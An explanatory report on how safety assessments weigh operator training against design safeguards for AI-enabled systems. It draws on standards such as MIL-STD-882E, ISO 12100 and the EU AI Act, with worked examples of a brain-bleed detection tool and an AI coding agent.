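# Operator training and technical safeguards against operator error in the safety assessment of AI-enabled systems

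## Operators, their errors and what a safety assessment asks

In safety engineering, an operator is the person who runs, directs or supervises a system while it is in use, such as the driver of a car that steers itself on the motorway or a radiologist who reads scans with the help of detection software. An organisation has two broad ways to keep operators' mistakes from hurting anyone. It can train operators, and it can build technical safeguards into the system, which are features that prevent a mistake, catch it or limit its effect. A safety assessment is a structured, evidence-based judgement of whether a system's risks are acceptable in a stated use. Part of the assessor's job is to judge how much the training and the safeguards each reduce those risks.

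An AI-enabled system is a machine, software product or service in which an AI component affects what the whole does. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper for the US Department of Transportation, compares such systems by who does the work. When a human does all of it, the hazards are human ones such as fatigue and distraction. Full automation replaces those with difficulties in complex surroundings, because software usually handles unforeseen circumstances worse than people do. Systems that share the work between human and software have both sets of hazards, plus others that come from the sharing, such as when a car returns control to a driver who is not paying attention. With good design, the human and the software can make up for each other's failures, so the paper does not conclude that shared systems are riskier overall.

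### Three meanings of "operator"

Writing about AI also uses "operator" in two other senses. One is the legal sense in the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines an operator as any provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes this as an overarching category that allows common provisions for everyone in the supply chain. The Act's nearest term to the engineering sense is "deployer", a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. But when a hospital buys a scan-reading tool, the deployer is the hospital, not the radiologist who uses the tool under the hospital's authority.

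AI companies use "operator" in a commercial sense. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word for those who build on Anthropic's programming interface, as distinct from the end users of what they build. If a bank puts Claude into its customer-service chat, the operator in this sense is the bank, not the employee who monitors the chats. From here on, this report uses the word only in the engineering sense, because only that sense refers to a person who can misread a screen.

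### Hazards, risk and the weak term in the sum

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) gives the standard definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, which Yu and colleagues write as R = P × S. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures have taken effect.

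P is hard to estimate reliably for operator mistakes. FDA considers the probability of such errors very difficult to determine, and adds that many of them are discovered only by watching people use the device. It therefore advises manufacturers to address any mistake that could cause serious harm, however rare they believe it to be. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says a common pitfall is to give a precise probability of human failure without documenting where the number came from, and notes that such numbers are usually very low. In the car industry, engineers rate a hazard by its severity, by exposure to it and by "controllability", roughly the chance that the people involved can still avert the harm. A good controllability score depends on what drivers can do, so it needs evidence about drivers.

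A full safety assessment involves more than this one calculation. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes the usual steps for functional safety, from hazard analysis and risk assessment through design and testing to monitoring in service. Developers may present the result as a safety case, an argument that must support each safety claim with evidence and reasoning. The report also found that machine-learning components have significant error rates, partly because sensors capture incomplete information and partly because the components are statistical. The operator of an AI-enabled system therefore often has to catch errors that the designers know will occur.

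### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Much of the vocabulary for human error comes from the British psychologist James Reason. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of the 2008 book *The Human Contribution*, Reason sorts errors by intention. If a person meant to act but the action did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. If the action went as planned but the plan was wrong, the error is a mistake. Some mistakes come from applying the wrong rule, and others from a gap in knowledge that the person is unaware of, as when a junior doctor has never learned that kidney patients need an adjusted dose. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, though Reason stresses in the next chapter, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*,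 that the person usually does not intend harm.

Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations can all occur when someone operates an AI coding agent, a program that edits files and runs commands on its own. The operator makes a slip if they mean to connect the agent to the test database but click on the live one just below it in the menu. They have a lapse if they give the agent administrator rights for a single repair and forget to withdraw them. They make a mistake if they leave it working overnight in the belief that it can only read files, when its settings also let it delete them. They commit a violation if company rules require a person to approve each command and they switch the approvals off because a deadline is near.

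Distinguishing types of error is useful because their remedies differ. According to HSE, slips and lapses are common in highly trained procedures, where people no longer need to concentrate, and training cannot eliminate them, though better design can make them less likely. For mistakes, the key remedy is training in good procedures. The remedies differ because, in Reason's account, practice makes a skill automatic, and automatic action leaves people prone to doing something other than what they intended. Reason (1995) concluded in *Understanding adverse events* that fallibility can be moderated but never eliminated, and that each type of error needs its own kind of management.

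An assessment of violations should examine the rule as well as the person who broke it. British Rail's rule book forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. On some wagons, the coupling was too short to reach unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only at the moment of contact, so the immediate way to join those wagons was to stand between them as they met. Reason reports that an unacceptable number of shunters died between the buffers each year in the years just before 1994. More training in the rule would not have fixed the short couplings that led shunters to break it.

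Accidents usually involve more than one type of error. Reason identifies three types in the Chernobyl disaster of 1986: mistakes by the people who planned the experiment, a slip by an operator who let the reactor's power fall too low, and then a series of deliberate departures from procedure.

### Operating errors and oversight failures

Reason's types describe what went wrong in the person. With an AI-enabled system, an assessor also needs to know whether the error began with the operator or the system. In an operating error, the operator takes a wrong action or chooses a wrong setting, while an oversight failure is a failure to notice or correct an error the system has made. Both categories can include more than one of Reason's types. For example, a tired radiologist who overlooks a bleed that the software also missed has had what Reason calls a non-detection, which belongs with the slips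 and lapses. A colleague who sees a doubtful shadow but reasons that the software would have flagged a real bleed has made what Reason calls a mistake.

Strigini and Gadala (2020), in *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems*, give an example that involves both an operating error and weak oversight. Someone sets the alarm limit on a heart-rate monitor too high. The patient's heart rate rises to a dangerous level, but the alarm does not sound, and nobody looks at the display because the staff rely on the alarm. The wrong limit is the operating error. The unwatched display is the weakness in oversight, and it would have done the same damage if the limit had been right but faulty software had kept the alarm from sounding. Training staff to set limits correctly addresses the first problem but not the second.

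One course seldom covers both operation and oversight. Training in operation teaches steps, and a trainee who gets a step wrong usually finds out at once. Training in oversight has to prepare people for system errors they will hardly ever see. Strigini and Gadala point out that users easily learn a device's regular functions by trying it, yet may be unable to judge how likely its very infrequent errors are. After training, operators learn from each uneventful shift that checking finds nothing. This is one cause of automation complacency, the reduced checking of a system that usually works. Reason lists inexperience and lack of training among the causes of non-detection, but the other causes on the list are mostly things no course can change, such as interruption, hurry, tiredness and not expecting a problem in that place.

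Even accurate teaching about a system can lead its users to make more errors. Strigini and Gadala cite research in which people who learned a device's reliability began to agree with it at about that rate. Suppose a device is right nine times in ten on a yes-or-no question, and its user accepts nine answers in ten without being able to tell which one to reject. Together they are right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, worse than the 90% from accepting everything. Some training helps users both operate a system correctly and notice its errors. A radiologist who knows which kinds of scan a tool was built for will avoid feeding it the wrong kind, and will also know when to distrust it. But much ordinary instruction covers how to operate the tool rather than its limits.

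### "Use error" and foreseeable misuse

IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability for medical devices, uses the term "use error" where many people would write "user error". It covers any action, or failure to act, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected, and it does not specify the cause. Strigini and Gadala explain that the drafters chose the term because they wanted designers to accept responsibility for usability. The companion guidance calls it "inappropriate to blame the user when problems occur". MHRA, Britain's medical-device regulator, adds in its *Guidance on applying human factors and usability engineering to medical devices* (2021) that the cause can be a mismatch between the user and the interface, the task or the surroundings, and that users may be unaware of the error. FDA includes training in its definition of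 the user interface, alongside displays and alarms, so under that definition a confusing course is a fault in the product, much as a confusing screen would be.

The definition of use error is hard to apply to AI in one respect. MHRA's notes exclude unexpected results caused by a device malfunction, but a detection tool that misses one bleed in ten may be performing to specification, in which case nothing has malfunctioned. FDA's wording is more helpful because it excludes only results caused solely by device failure. A miss by the tool that a radiologist then accepts can still count as a use error. Without some such reading, the engineers who test the software and the specialists who test the interface could both leave oversight failures unexamined.

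Strigini and Gadala complain instead that the standards have only moved the blame from users to the designers of user interfaces. In one official example, a portable device runs out of battery after a user disregards a warning symbol. The implied remedy is a more noticeable symbol, but this may make matters worse if the user has learned to ignore the symbol because it often appears too early.

The standard also excludes "abnormal use", meaning deliberate acts that no reasonable interface design could control, such as sabotage. The boundary is hard to draw. A nurse who widens a monitor's alarm limits because constant false alarms are a dangerous distraction is acting deliberately, so an interviewer might well record this as abnormal use. Strigini and Gadala object that the manufacturer could have removed the nurse's reason for doing this by reducing the false alarms.

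"Reasonably foreseeable misuse", a term in the AI Act, settles such cases more firmly. In the European Commission's text it is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Intent no longer ends the inquiry. The assessor asks whether somebody could have predicted the behaviour, and many violations of the shunters' kind are easy to predict. (In older European device law, MHRA warns, "misuse" is best read as plain use error.)

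### A tool that flags brain bleeds

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a tool that examines CT scans of the head, flags suspected bleeding and moves those scans to the top of the radiologists' reading list. Its stated use is to set the reading order, and a radiologist still reads every scan. For each error the operators could make, the assessor asks what would prevent it, what would catch it and what evidence supports those answers.

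| What can go wrong | What would stop it | What would catch it | What evidence would show this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip: a radiographer sends the wrong set of images | The tool rejects images of a type it cannot handle | The radiologist notices on opening the scan | Trials with wrong images on purpose |
| Lapse: nobody reconnects the tool after maintenance | The tool reconnects by itself | The list shows "not analysed", distinct from "no flag" | A planned disconnection on an ordinary day |
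| Mistake: a new doctor takes "no flag" to mean "no bleed" | Clearer wording on the screen, and training | A senior colleague rereads the scan | Observation of new doctors with unflagged bleeds |
| Violation: night staff leave unflagged scans until morning | Enough staff to read them at night | An alert when a scan waits too long | Logs of reading times, by hour |
| Oversight failure: the tool misses a thin bleed and the radiologist passes the scan | The radiologist records a finding before seeing the tool's result | A second reader who knows neither result | A count of the tool's misses that radiologists found |

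The delay at night is foreseeable misuse. The tool is meant to tell staff which scans can wait, so a tired team will let those scans wait. The hospital may offer a certificate of course attendance as its safeguard against the new doctor's mistake. HSE warns against relying on well-trained operators when it is unclear how their training helps prevent accidents, and safety standards rank design changes above training. The assessor would rather know whether new doctors find a bleed on a scan the tool has not flagged.

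The row for oversight failure is the hardest to fill. The tool's result can't be hidden until the radiologist has committed to a finding, because the tool works by reordering the list and a scan's position reveals the result. Software that compares the radiologist's report with the tool's output would catch disagreements, but not a bleed that both have missed.

Here too, a high overall detection rate can hide poor performance on the cases the tool misses. Suppose the hospital scans 10,000 heads a year, 500 of them have a bleed, and the tool flags 450 of those. Working with the tool, the radiologists find 480, or 96%. They could reach that figure by confirming all 450 flagged bleeds and finding only 30 of the 50 that the tool missed, which means they would miss 40% of the bleeds that the tool doesn't flag. Only a separate count of those 50 cases would show this. The count has to come from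 this hospital, since the National Academies committee notes that medical imaging systems often do worse on a different mix of patients from the one they were trained on. It also has to cover months of ordinary work because, as Strigini and Gadala point out, a test of people's first use of a device is unlikely to show over-reliance.

On these figures, the residual risk is 20 patients a year with a bleed that nobody has seen. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many the department missed each year without the tool, so the hospital needs to collect that number before installation.

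## Why safety standards rank training below design

The hospital could address most of the errors in its table by either changing the tool or training its staff. Safety standards rank these options in an order of precedence. Designers should first remove hazards, then guard against those they can't remove, and rely on warnings and training only for what remains. This order appears in standards for military systems, machinery and medical devices, and in the EU AI Act, but the four texts differ in how strictly they rank training last.

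### Five steps in the US military standard

The most detailed version of this ranking is in MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is an amended edition of the same standard. According to *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* by AcqNotes, a guide to defence procurement, the standard's safety process must also cover hazards from AI and autonomous weapons.

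The 2012 text lists five kinds of measure in order of decreasing effectiveness. Applied to an AI coding agent that could delete a company's customer database, they might look like this:

1. Choose a design that eliminates the hazard. The agent works on a copy, so no command can reach the real database.
2. Alter the design to make harm less likely or less severe. The agent works on the real database but can change only a hundred records a day.
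3. Add an engineered feature that interrupts the accident. Software holds every deletion until a fresh backup exists.
4. Add a warning device. A message tells the operator that the next command will delete records.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The company teaches operators to check which database the agent is connected to.

A team moves down the list when the measures above are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough.

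The Department of Defense also limits the credit a team can claim for training. The team rates each hazard by severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and by probability, from frequent to improbable, and a matrix converts the two ratings into a risk level. A separate level, "eliminated", is for hazards that can no longer occur, and training cannot move a hazard there. For a hazard that could kill someone, the lowest level short of elimination is "medium", so training cannot reduce the risk to "low", however effective it is. A design change could, but only by making the worst outcome negligible.

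Training and the other measures in the last step should also not be the only protection against a hazard that could kill, permanently disable, put three people in hospital or cost $1 million. The word "should" makes this strong advice rather than a ban. AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, which draws on an Air Force handbook from 2000, has a stricter rule that nobody may rely on written warnings alone for hazards in the two worst categories without a specific waiver.

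### Machinery, medical devices and the AI Act

The international machinery standard ISO 12100, reproduced as a national standard in the Department of Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), sets out three steps for reducing risk. The first is inherently safe design, such as limiting the force of a moving part so that it can't injure anyone. The second is adding guards and protective devices. The third is providing "information for use", which includes warnings, instructions and a description of the training that operators need.

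ISO 12100 is the strictest of the four texts on training. It treats training, experience and ability as factors in risk, but designers may not substitute them for a practicable design change or safeguard. If a measure depends on training or attention, designers must take into account its "relatively low reliability" compared with "proven technical protective measures". *Safety of machinery* (2025), ISO's draft revision of the standard, keeps both rules and adds the "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI to the causes of malfunction.

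These rules apply to the designer. The employer is responsible for providing training, supervision, work permits and any extra guards, and ISO 12100 states that there is no hierarchy among these measures. The standard therefore gives a hospital or factory that has bought a finished product no basis for choosing between adding a safeguard and running a course.

ISO 14971 sets this order for medical devices. FDA summarises the standard's options, "in order of preference and effectiveness", as inherent safety by design, protective measures in the device or its manufacture, and information for safety. A connector that fits only the right component is safety by design, a software interlock is a protective measure, and training users to avoid an error is information for safety. According to Medical Device HQ's *What is new in ISO 14971:2019*, the 2019 edition was the first to name training in that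 last category. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* describes training as a means of conveying safety information. That is a narrow view, because training can also build skill, and a radiologist can know that a tool misses thin bleeds and still be poor at finding them.

The same order is in the EU AI Act, whose text is in the European Commission's *Article 9*. Under paragraph 5, risk management for a high-risk AI system must ensure:

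- that design and development eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible"
- that mitigation and control measures address risks that cannot be eliminated, where appropriate
- that deployers receive the required information and, "where appropriate", training.

The provider must also consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer. Other articles deal with the deployer's own duties.

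Unlike ISO 12100, Article 9 of the EU AI Act does not explicitly forbid using training as a substitute for safe design, so its ranking of design above training depends on the phrase "technically feasible". Paragraph 3 also limits the article to risks that design or "adequate technical information" can reasonably reduce. Read literally, this excludes risks that only practice could reduce, even though paragraph 5 lists training as a measure.

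| Text | Place of training | Place of an alarm | When less than a design change will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Last of five | Fourth of five | Design changes are not feasible within cost, schedule and performance, or do not reduce the risk enough |
| ISO 12100 | Employer's measure; the designer describes what is needed | Last of three, with information for use | Safer design is not practicable, or does not reduce the risk enough |
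| ISO 14971, as FDA presents it | Last of three | Second of three, with interlocks | Design changes are not possible or not practical |
| AI Act, Article 9(5) | Last of three | Not mentioned | Eliminating the risk is not technically feasible |

How a standard classifies alarms matters for AI-enabled systems, because many of their safeguards are messages on a screen. A warning that the next command will delete records does not prevent the deletion if the operator clicks past it. ISO 12100 would class this warning with instructions, while ISO 14971 would class it with interlocks. An assessor who reads "protective measure" in a safety case should therefore check whether the measure acts on its own or needs someone to react.

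### The argument for the ranking

The drafters give their reasons briefly. Together with some common experience, those reasons make an argument with four premises:

1. Trained people still make errors at some rate.
2. The rate rises in the rare, hurried situations where errors do the most harm.
3. Built-in measures work without anyone's attention.
4. Training fades and staff leave, while a design stays in place.

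If all four are true, a designer who could use either a built-in measure or a course should choose the built-in measure.

Few dispute that trained people make mistakes, and HSE and Reason both hold that training cannot eliminate slips. But that alone is weak grounds for ranking training below design, because machines fail too. The argument also needs a comparison of how often trained people and machines fail, and ISO 12100 makes that comparison only with technical measures that are "proven".

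The premise about hurried situations is plausible, but none of the four texts quantifies it. ISO 12100 requires designers to take account of stress and fatigue, and to foresee reflex reactions during a malfunction and pressure to keep a machine running. Operators also get little practice with rare situations. A steel guard is as strong in an emergency as at any other time, but an AI component may be less reliable. The National Academies committee found that machine-learning methods tend to favour common cases and make more mistakes in uncommon ones. The operator and an AI safeguard may therefore both be least reliable in unusual situations.

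Built-in measures differ in how well they work unattended. Giving the agent only a copy of the database protects the original without requiring anyone to remember anything. The hold on deletions works only while the backup system is working, and the on-screen warning works only if someone reads it attentively. ISO 12100 partly reflects these differences, stating that inherently safe features are likely to remain effective, whereas experience shows that even well-designed safeguards can fail and that people may not follow instructions.

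Staff turnover is the simplest reason. AcqNotes lists it as a weakness of procedures and training, but not of warning devices. If a quarter of the operators are replaced each year and the course is never run again, about 44% of operators will not have taken it after two years (1 − 0.75²). Good design also reduces the need for training and retraining, a benefit listed in FDA's *Human Factors Medical Devices*.

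AI weakens the other half of that premise, because AI components change too. The National Academies committee says a system working in the open world has to keep adapting. If a new kind of vehicle appears on the roads, engineers must collect data on it, retrain the perception software and modify the controls. Each update could change which cases the software gets wrong, so a previously tested safeguard may need retesting, and what operators learned about the old version's mistakes may no longer apply. Model updates don't create this problem for a permission limit enforced outside the model.

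### Faults that nobody listed

The order of precedence starts from a list of hazards and their causes, and for machine learning that list will always be missing some causes. Engineers specify a machine learning component largely through its training data, and the National Academies committee points out that they can't collect data for every combination of inputs. In one of the committee's examples, a system meant to tell bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background, which an engineer listing possible faults would probably not have thought of.

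Unforeseen faults are a serious problem for safeguards aimed at particular faults, but less so for those that limit what a system can do. If a robot arm can't push hard enough to hurt anyone, the reason it moved doesn't matter. An agent with access to only a copy of a database can't destroy the original, whether through a bug, a misread instruction or something nobody has thought of. Training has no advantage here, because an instructor can't teach operators about a fault nobody knows about. An experienced operator may still sense that something is wrong, but that takes general judgement, which a short course on the product is unlikely to teach.

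Limiting what a system can do does not prevent harm from something it fails to do. The tool that flags brain bleeds causes harm when it fails to flag one. Its developers can improve detection and the hospital can add another reader, but restricting the tool's permissions would not prevent the missed bleed. The order of precedence therefore gives clearer answers for operating errors, such as connecting an agent to the wrong database, than for oversight failures.

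FDA lists automating functions that people often get wrong by hand as an inherent safety measure, but this measure needs particular care. Suppose an AI component sets the alarm limits on a heart-rate monitor, so that nurses can no longer set them wrongly. If the component sometimes chooses a bad limit, a nurse now has to notice it. The designer has replaced a possible operating error with a possible oversight failure. That may be a good trade, but it doesn't eliminate the hazard. Under ISO 12100, the designer would have to add the new hazard to the list and deal with it.

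### Safeguards that fail or get in the way

Some safeguards are themselves AI models. The National Academies committee gives the example of a driver-assistance system meant only for motorways, in daylight and good weather. Ideally, a detector would recognise fog and stop the system from operating, but if the detector relies on machine learning, it will make errors too. Fog that obscures the camera's view could cause both the driving software and the detector to fail, and ISO's draft notes that such common causes make redundancy less effective. Detectors for unfamiliar objects can also fail, because a classifier learns only the features it needs to separate the classes in its training data and may not register a new object that differs in some other way.

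Although an AI safeguard is technical, it must be "proven" before it outranks training, and a record of past reliability is hard to use as proof. The Department of Defense says that historical data cannot establish the failure probability of a software function. Its standard bases the amount of analysis and testing on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. For software with full control over something that could kill, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test in depth. They may skip the code analysis only if a person or another system must complete each command and redundant, independent mechanisms cover each hazardous condition, so one operator with an "approve" button would not be enough.

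A safeguard that works as designed can still block the right action. Suppose the coding agent issues 10,000 commands a month, of which 10 would destroy data. A filter stops 9 of those 10 and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless commands. Operators then see about 109 blocked commands, about 100 of them harmless. Someone will soon look for a way to switch the filter off, and if they find one, all 10 destructive commands get through. ISO 12100 requires designers to consider the incentive to bypass a safeguard, for instance when it slows production or is hard to use. ISO's draft adds the case of a safeguard that prevents a task altogether. The comparison with training therefore has to allow for some bypassing of the filter.

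### Operators who rescue the system

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, objects to the view of people behind the ranking. The aim of traditional safety work, which he calls Safety-I, is for as few things as possible to go wrong, and it tends to treat people as a source of error. Under what he calls Safety-II, the aim is to make as many things as possible go right. On this view, work usually succeeds because people adjust to conditions that designers did not foresee, and an assessor who studies only failures will miss those adjustments.

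A nurse might phone to say that a patient is getting worse, and the radiologist might then read that patient's scan at once, although the tool has left it at the bottom of the list. If the scan shows a bleed, the nurse and radiologist have corrected the tool's miss, but there may be no incident report. An assessor who relies on incident reports will then overestimate how much harm people cause relative to the harm they prevent.

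Hollnagel is right about that bias, and the objection counts against any design that would stop the radiologist from opening scans out of order. It is a much weaker argument for replacing a safeguard with a training course. The rescue depended on an unplanned phone call, and an assessor can't assume that the next patient's nurse will make one. The time, information and working controls that can make rescues more likely are also design measures.

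### What the order forbids

All four texts allow reliance on training. They call for designers to address the remaining risk through information, which can include training. FDA adds that a hazard may need several strategies because any one may be only partly effective. ISO 12100 forbids using training in place of a better measure that is practicable, and the other texts support the same rule less strongly. The rule holds despite the objections as long as "better" means better in tests and in daily use, which may not be true of an untested AI filter.

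"Our operators are trained" is therefore an incomplete answer to an assessor. The developer also has to show which design changes and safeguards it considered and why it rejected them. The Department of Defense requires programmes to document the possible measures and the risk reduction they expect from each, then validate that the selected measures are effective. This applies equally to training and interlocks.

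The company with the coding agent would probably fail this test if it offered only a training course. A copy of the database is an ordinary precaution that would protect the original even if every operator forgot the training. The hospital has a better case for relying on its radiologists, because it can make fewer design changes. But a second reader is technically feasible, so the hospital would need to explain why it decided against one.

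## How assessment frameworks check operator training

When a hospital or software company relies on training, an assessor needs evidence that the training worked. Several frameworks for AI-enabled systems include requirements for this, and they differ most in the evidence they accept. Under the weakest, a company complies by taking some step to educate its staff, while the most demanding has testers watch what people do when the system goes wrong.

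### Three standards of proof

Evidence that operators are trained can meet one of three standards:

- Attendance: the training took place. A certificate, a signed register or a log of who opened an online course can show this.
- Tested competence: the operator could do the task, or answer questions about it, when somebody checked.
- Performance at failure: the operator noticed and dealt with a failure of the system, in a real incident or a staged one.

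The hospital with the tool that flags brain bleeds could collect all three kinds of evidence. Its register might show that every radiologist attended the supplier's presentation. A quiz would add some evidence of competence, depending on the questions. If only four of its 20 questions concern the tool's limits and the pass mark is 16, a radiologist can get all four wrong and still pass. To assess performance at failure, the hospital would need to know how its radiologists did on scans where the tool had missed a bleed.

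The right standard for checking training depends on the error the training is meant to prevent. Passing a quiz is decent evidence that an operator won't make mistakes from lack of knowledge, such as a new doctor believing that "no flag" means "no bleed". It is poor evidence against slips and oversight failures, because someone who can list a tool's weaknesses may still not look for them when tired.

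An assessor also has to check whose performance the evidence covers. A test of six volunteers may show that people can supervise the tool, but it does not show that a particular doctor on duty can.

### AI literacy after the Digital Omnibus

The EU AI Act has one training rule for AI in general and stricter ones for high-risk systems. The general rule, Article 4, makes providers and deployers responsible for the "AI literacy" of their staff and anyone else who operates AI on their behalf, such as a freelance radiologist using AI to read a hospital's scans. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

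The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened Article 4 of the AI Act when it took effect on 27 July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the old and new wording. Providers and deployers used to have to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. They now have to take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

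According to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*, an amendment proposed in November 2025 would have weakened the duty even more by replacing the mandatory rule. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records a vote of 569 to 45 for a version that still required companies to take steps to improve AI literacy. The final text is close to that version.

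The change affects what a company has to show an assessor. Under the old wording, the company needed some idea of what level of literacy was sufficient, and the obvious way to find out whether staff had reached it was to test them. Under the new wording, even a course that teaches people very little is arguably a measure to support literacy, so an attendance record would probably be enough.

The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance and the European AI Board to adopt recommendations that include common objectives. The examples and recommendations might describe good training in some detail, but Article 4 itself will still not require training to achieve any result.

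That matters most where no stricter rule applies. This is probably the case for the company with the AI coding agent, since an agent that works on an ordinary customer database is unlikely to count as high-risk. Such a company could comply with the AI Act by giving its engineers a general talk about AI that doesn't mention the database.

### Competent people for high-risk systems

Article 26(2) also requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Because the article lists competence separately from training, a certificate of attendance should not be enough. Operators also need authority to use their training. For example, a radiographer who spots a bleed that the tool has missed must be able to move the scan up the list. But the article sets no test, pass mark or renewal period.

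Article 14 in turn requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. For systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data, at least two competent and trained people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

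This list could serve as a course syllabus, but nobody has to test the actual overseers on it. The provider, sometimes with an outside body, assesses the product before sale, when the deployer has not yet chosen who will supervise it. A national market surveillance authority can later investigate whether the overseers are competent, but the deployer does not need its approval before they start work.

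None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The bleed tool would normally fall under the later date. A tool put on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

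The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for AI in medical devices and some other products, where product law already gives equivalent protection. This could remove some of Article 14's design requirements, but the hospital would still have to choose competent people because the Commission's power does not cover Article 26.

The Omnibus moved factory machinery to the list of products, including aircraft and cars, to which most of the Act does not apply directly. By August 2028, the Commission must add requirements to machinery law that reflect Article 14 and the Act's other design rules, but it does not have to carry over Article 26. The duty to train someone who runs an AI-controlled press will therefore come mainly from workplace safety law, much as ISO 12100 leaves training to the employer.

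### Two voluntary frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and is now updating it. A companion Playbook suggests actions for each part of the framework. Organisations may adopt as many or as few of these as they like, so an assessor learns little from a claim to "follow NIST" without knowing which ones the organisation adopted.

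MAP 3.4, the item on operator training, calls on organisations to define, assess and document "processes for operator and practitioner proficiency with AI system performance and trustworthiness", as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.4*. This is more useful than general AI literacy, because the operator has to know how well a particular system performs. But the organisation assesses the process, so it could review its training programme every year, find it well organised and never test an operator. MAP 3.5, in the core tables of the NIST framework, has the same weakness, because it calls for defined, assessed and documented processes for human oversight.

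NIST's later profile for generative AI goes further. Its suggested actions, listed in myctrl.tools' *MAP-3*, include certification programmes that test proficiency, separate tests for the people and the AI, and continual monitoring of their combined results.

The earlier hospital example shows why separate tests and joint monitoring are both needed. The radiologists found only 30 of the 50 bleeds that the tool missed. Suppose the same radiologists find 94% of bleeds when tested without the tool. If the bleeds the tool missed were no harder to see than the rest, the radiologists should have found about 47 of them. The unaided test alone would not have revealed this shortfall, which could mean that those bleeds were harder to see or that the radiologists checked unflagged scans less carefully.

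Outside auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the international standard for AI management systems, but not against NIST's framework. Clause 7.2 covers people whose work affects the organisation's AI performance. The organisation must decide what competence they need and ensure they have it on the basis of suitable education, training or experience. It must act to close any gap, evaluate whether the action worked, and keep documents as evidence of competence.

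Under a lenient reading of this clause, a radiologist with a medical degree and ten years of practice could count as competent to supervise a tool introduced last month. The duty to evaluate training is more demanding. If the hospital runs a course because its radiologists do not understand the tool, it has to check whether they understand it afterwards, which an attendance register cannot show, and an auditor can ask for the results. How strict the check is depends largely on the auditor, since the clause does not rule out a feedback form on which the radiologists rate the course.

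### Weapons and other military systems

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so defence ministries set their own rules. The US Department of Defense (DoD) policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023. The *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), DoD's guide to testing autonomous systems, still covers the directive. Under the directive, the armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what the weapon can do and how to use it. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions.

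A training certificate shows only that somebody attended, however good the training was. The directive partly makes up for this by requiring realistic tests of the weapon. It also requires the weapon's interface to be readily understandable to trained operators. Testers can check this only with people whose training resembles what ordinary crews will receive.

The department's test manual, DoDM 5000.101, is more demanding about evidence and applies to AI-enabled systems generally, not only weapons. In it, DoD (2024) instructs operational test agencies to collect data on how people and the system work together. The evaluation must include:

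- how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected range of performance
- whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent unintended results
- the quality of the instructions and resources that they receive

This kind of test provides evidence of how users perform when the system fails. Poor instructions also count as a finding about the system, much as the FDA counts training as part of a medical device's user interface. If half the users in a test do not notice that a target-recognition system has stopped working in fog, the programme has to consider the display and the training course as well as the users.

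The manual has limits as a check on training. It sets no pass mark for users' reactions. It evaluates a system with the people who take part in the test, so a good result does not certify anyone who joins the unit later. Programme managers must plan for further testing after the system enters service, but the triggers the manual describes are changes such as new sensors, data and threats, and do not include staff turnover. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature, which leaves out most AI coding agents.

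The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), a policy on dependable AI, describes the training itself more fully. Under the policy, training should help users to understand a system's behaviour and limits and to calibrate their trust in it, relying on it more in conditions where it performs well and less where it does not. The ministry also calls it "essential" for training to include edge cases that strain the team and force it back to earlier ways of working. For example, a ship's crew that normally uses software to track nearby vessels might have to practise tracking them by hand after the software has failed. Both the people who run a system and those who decide whether to use it need training.

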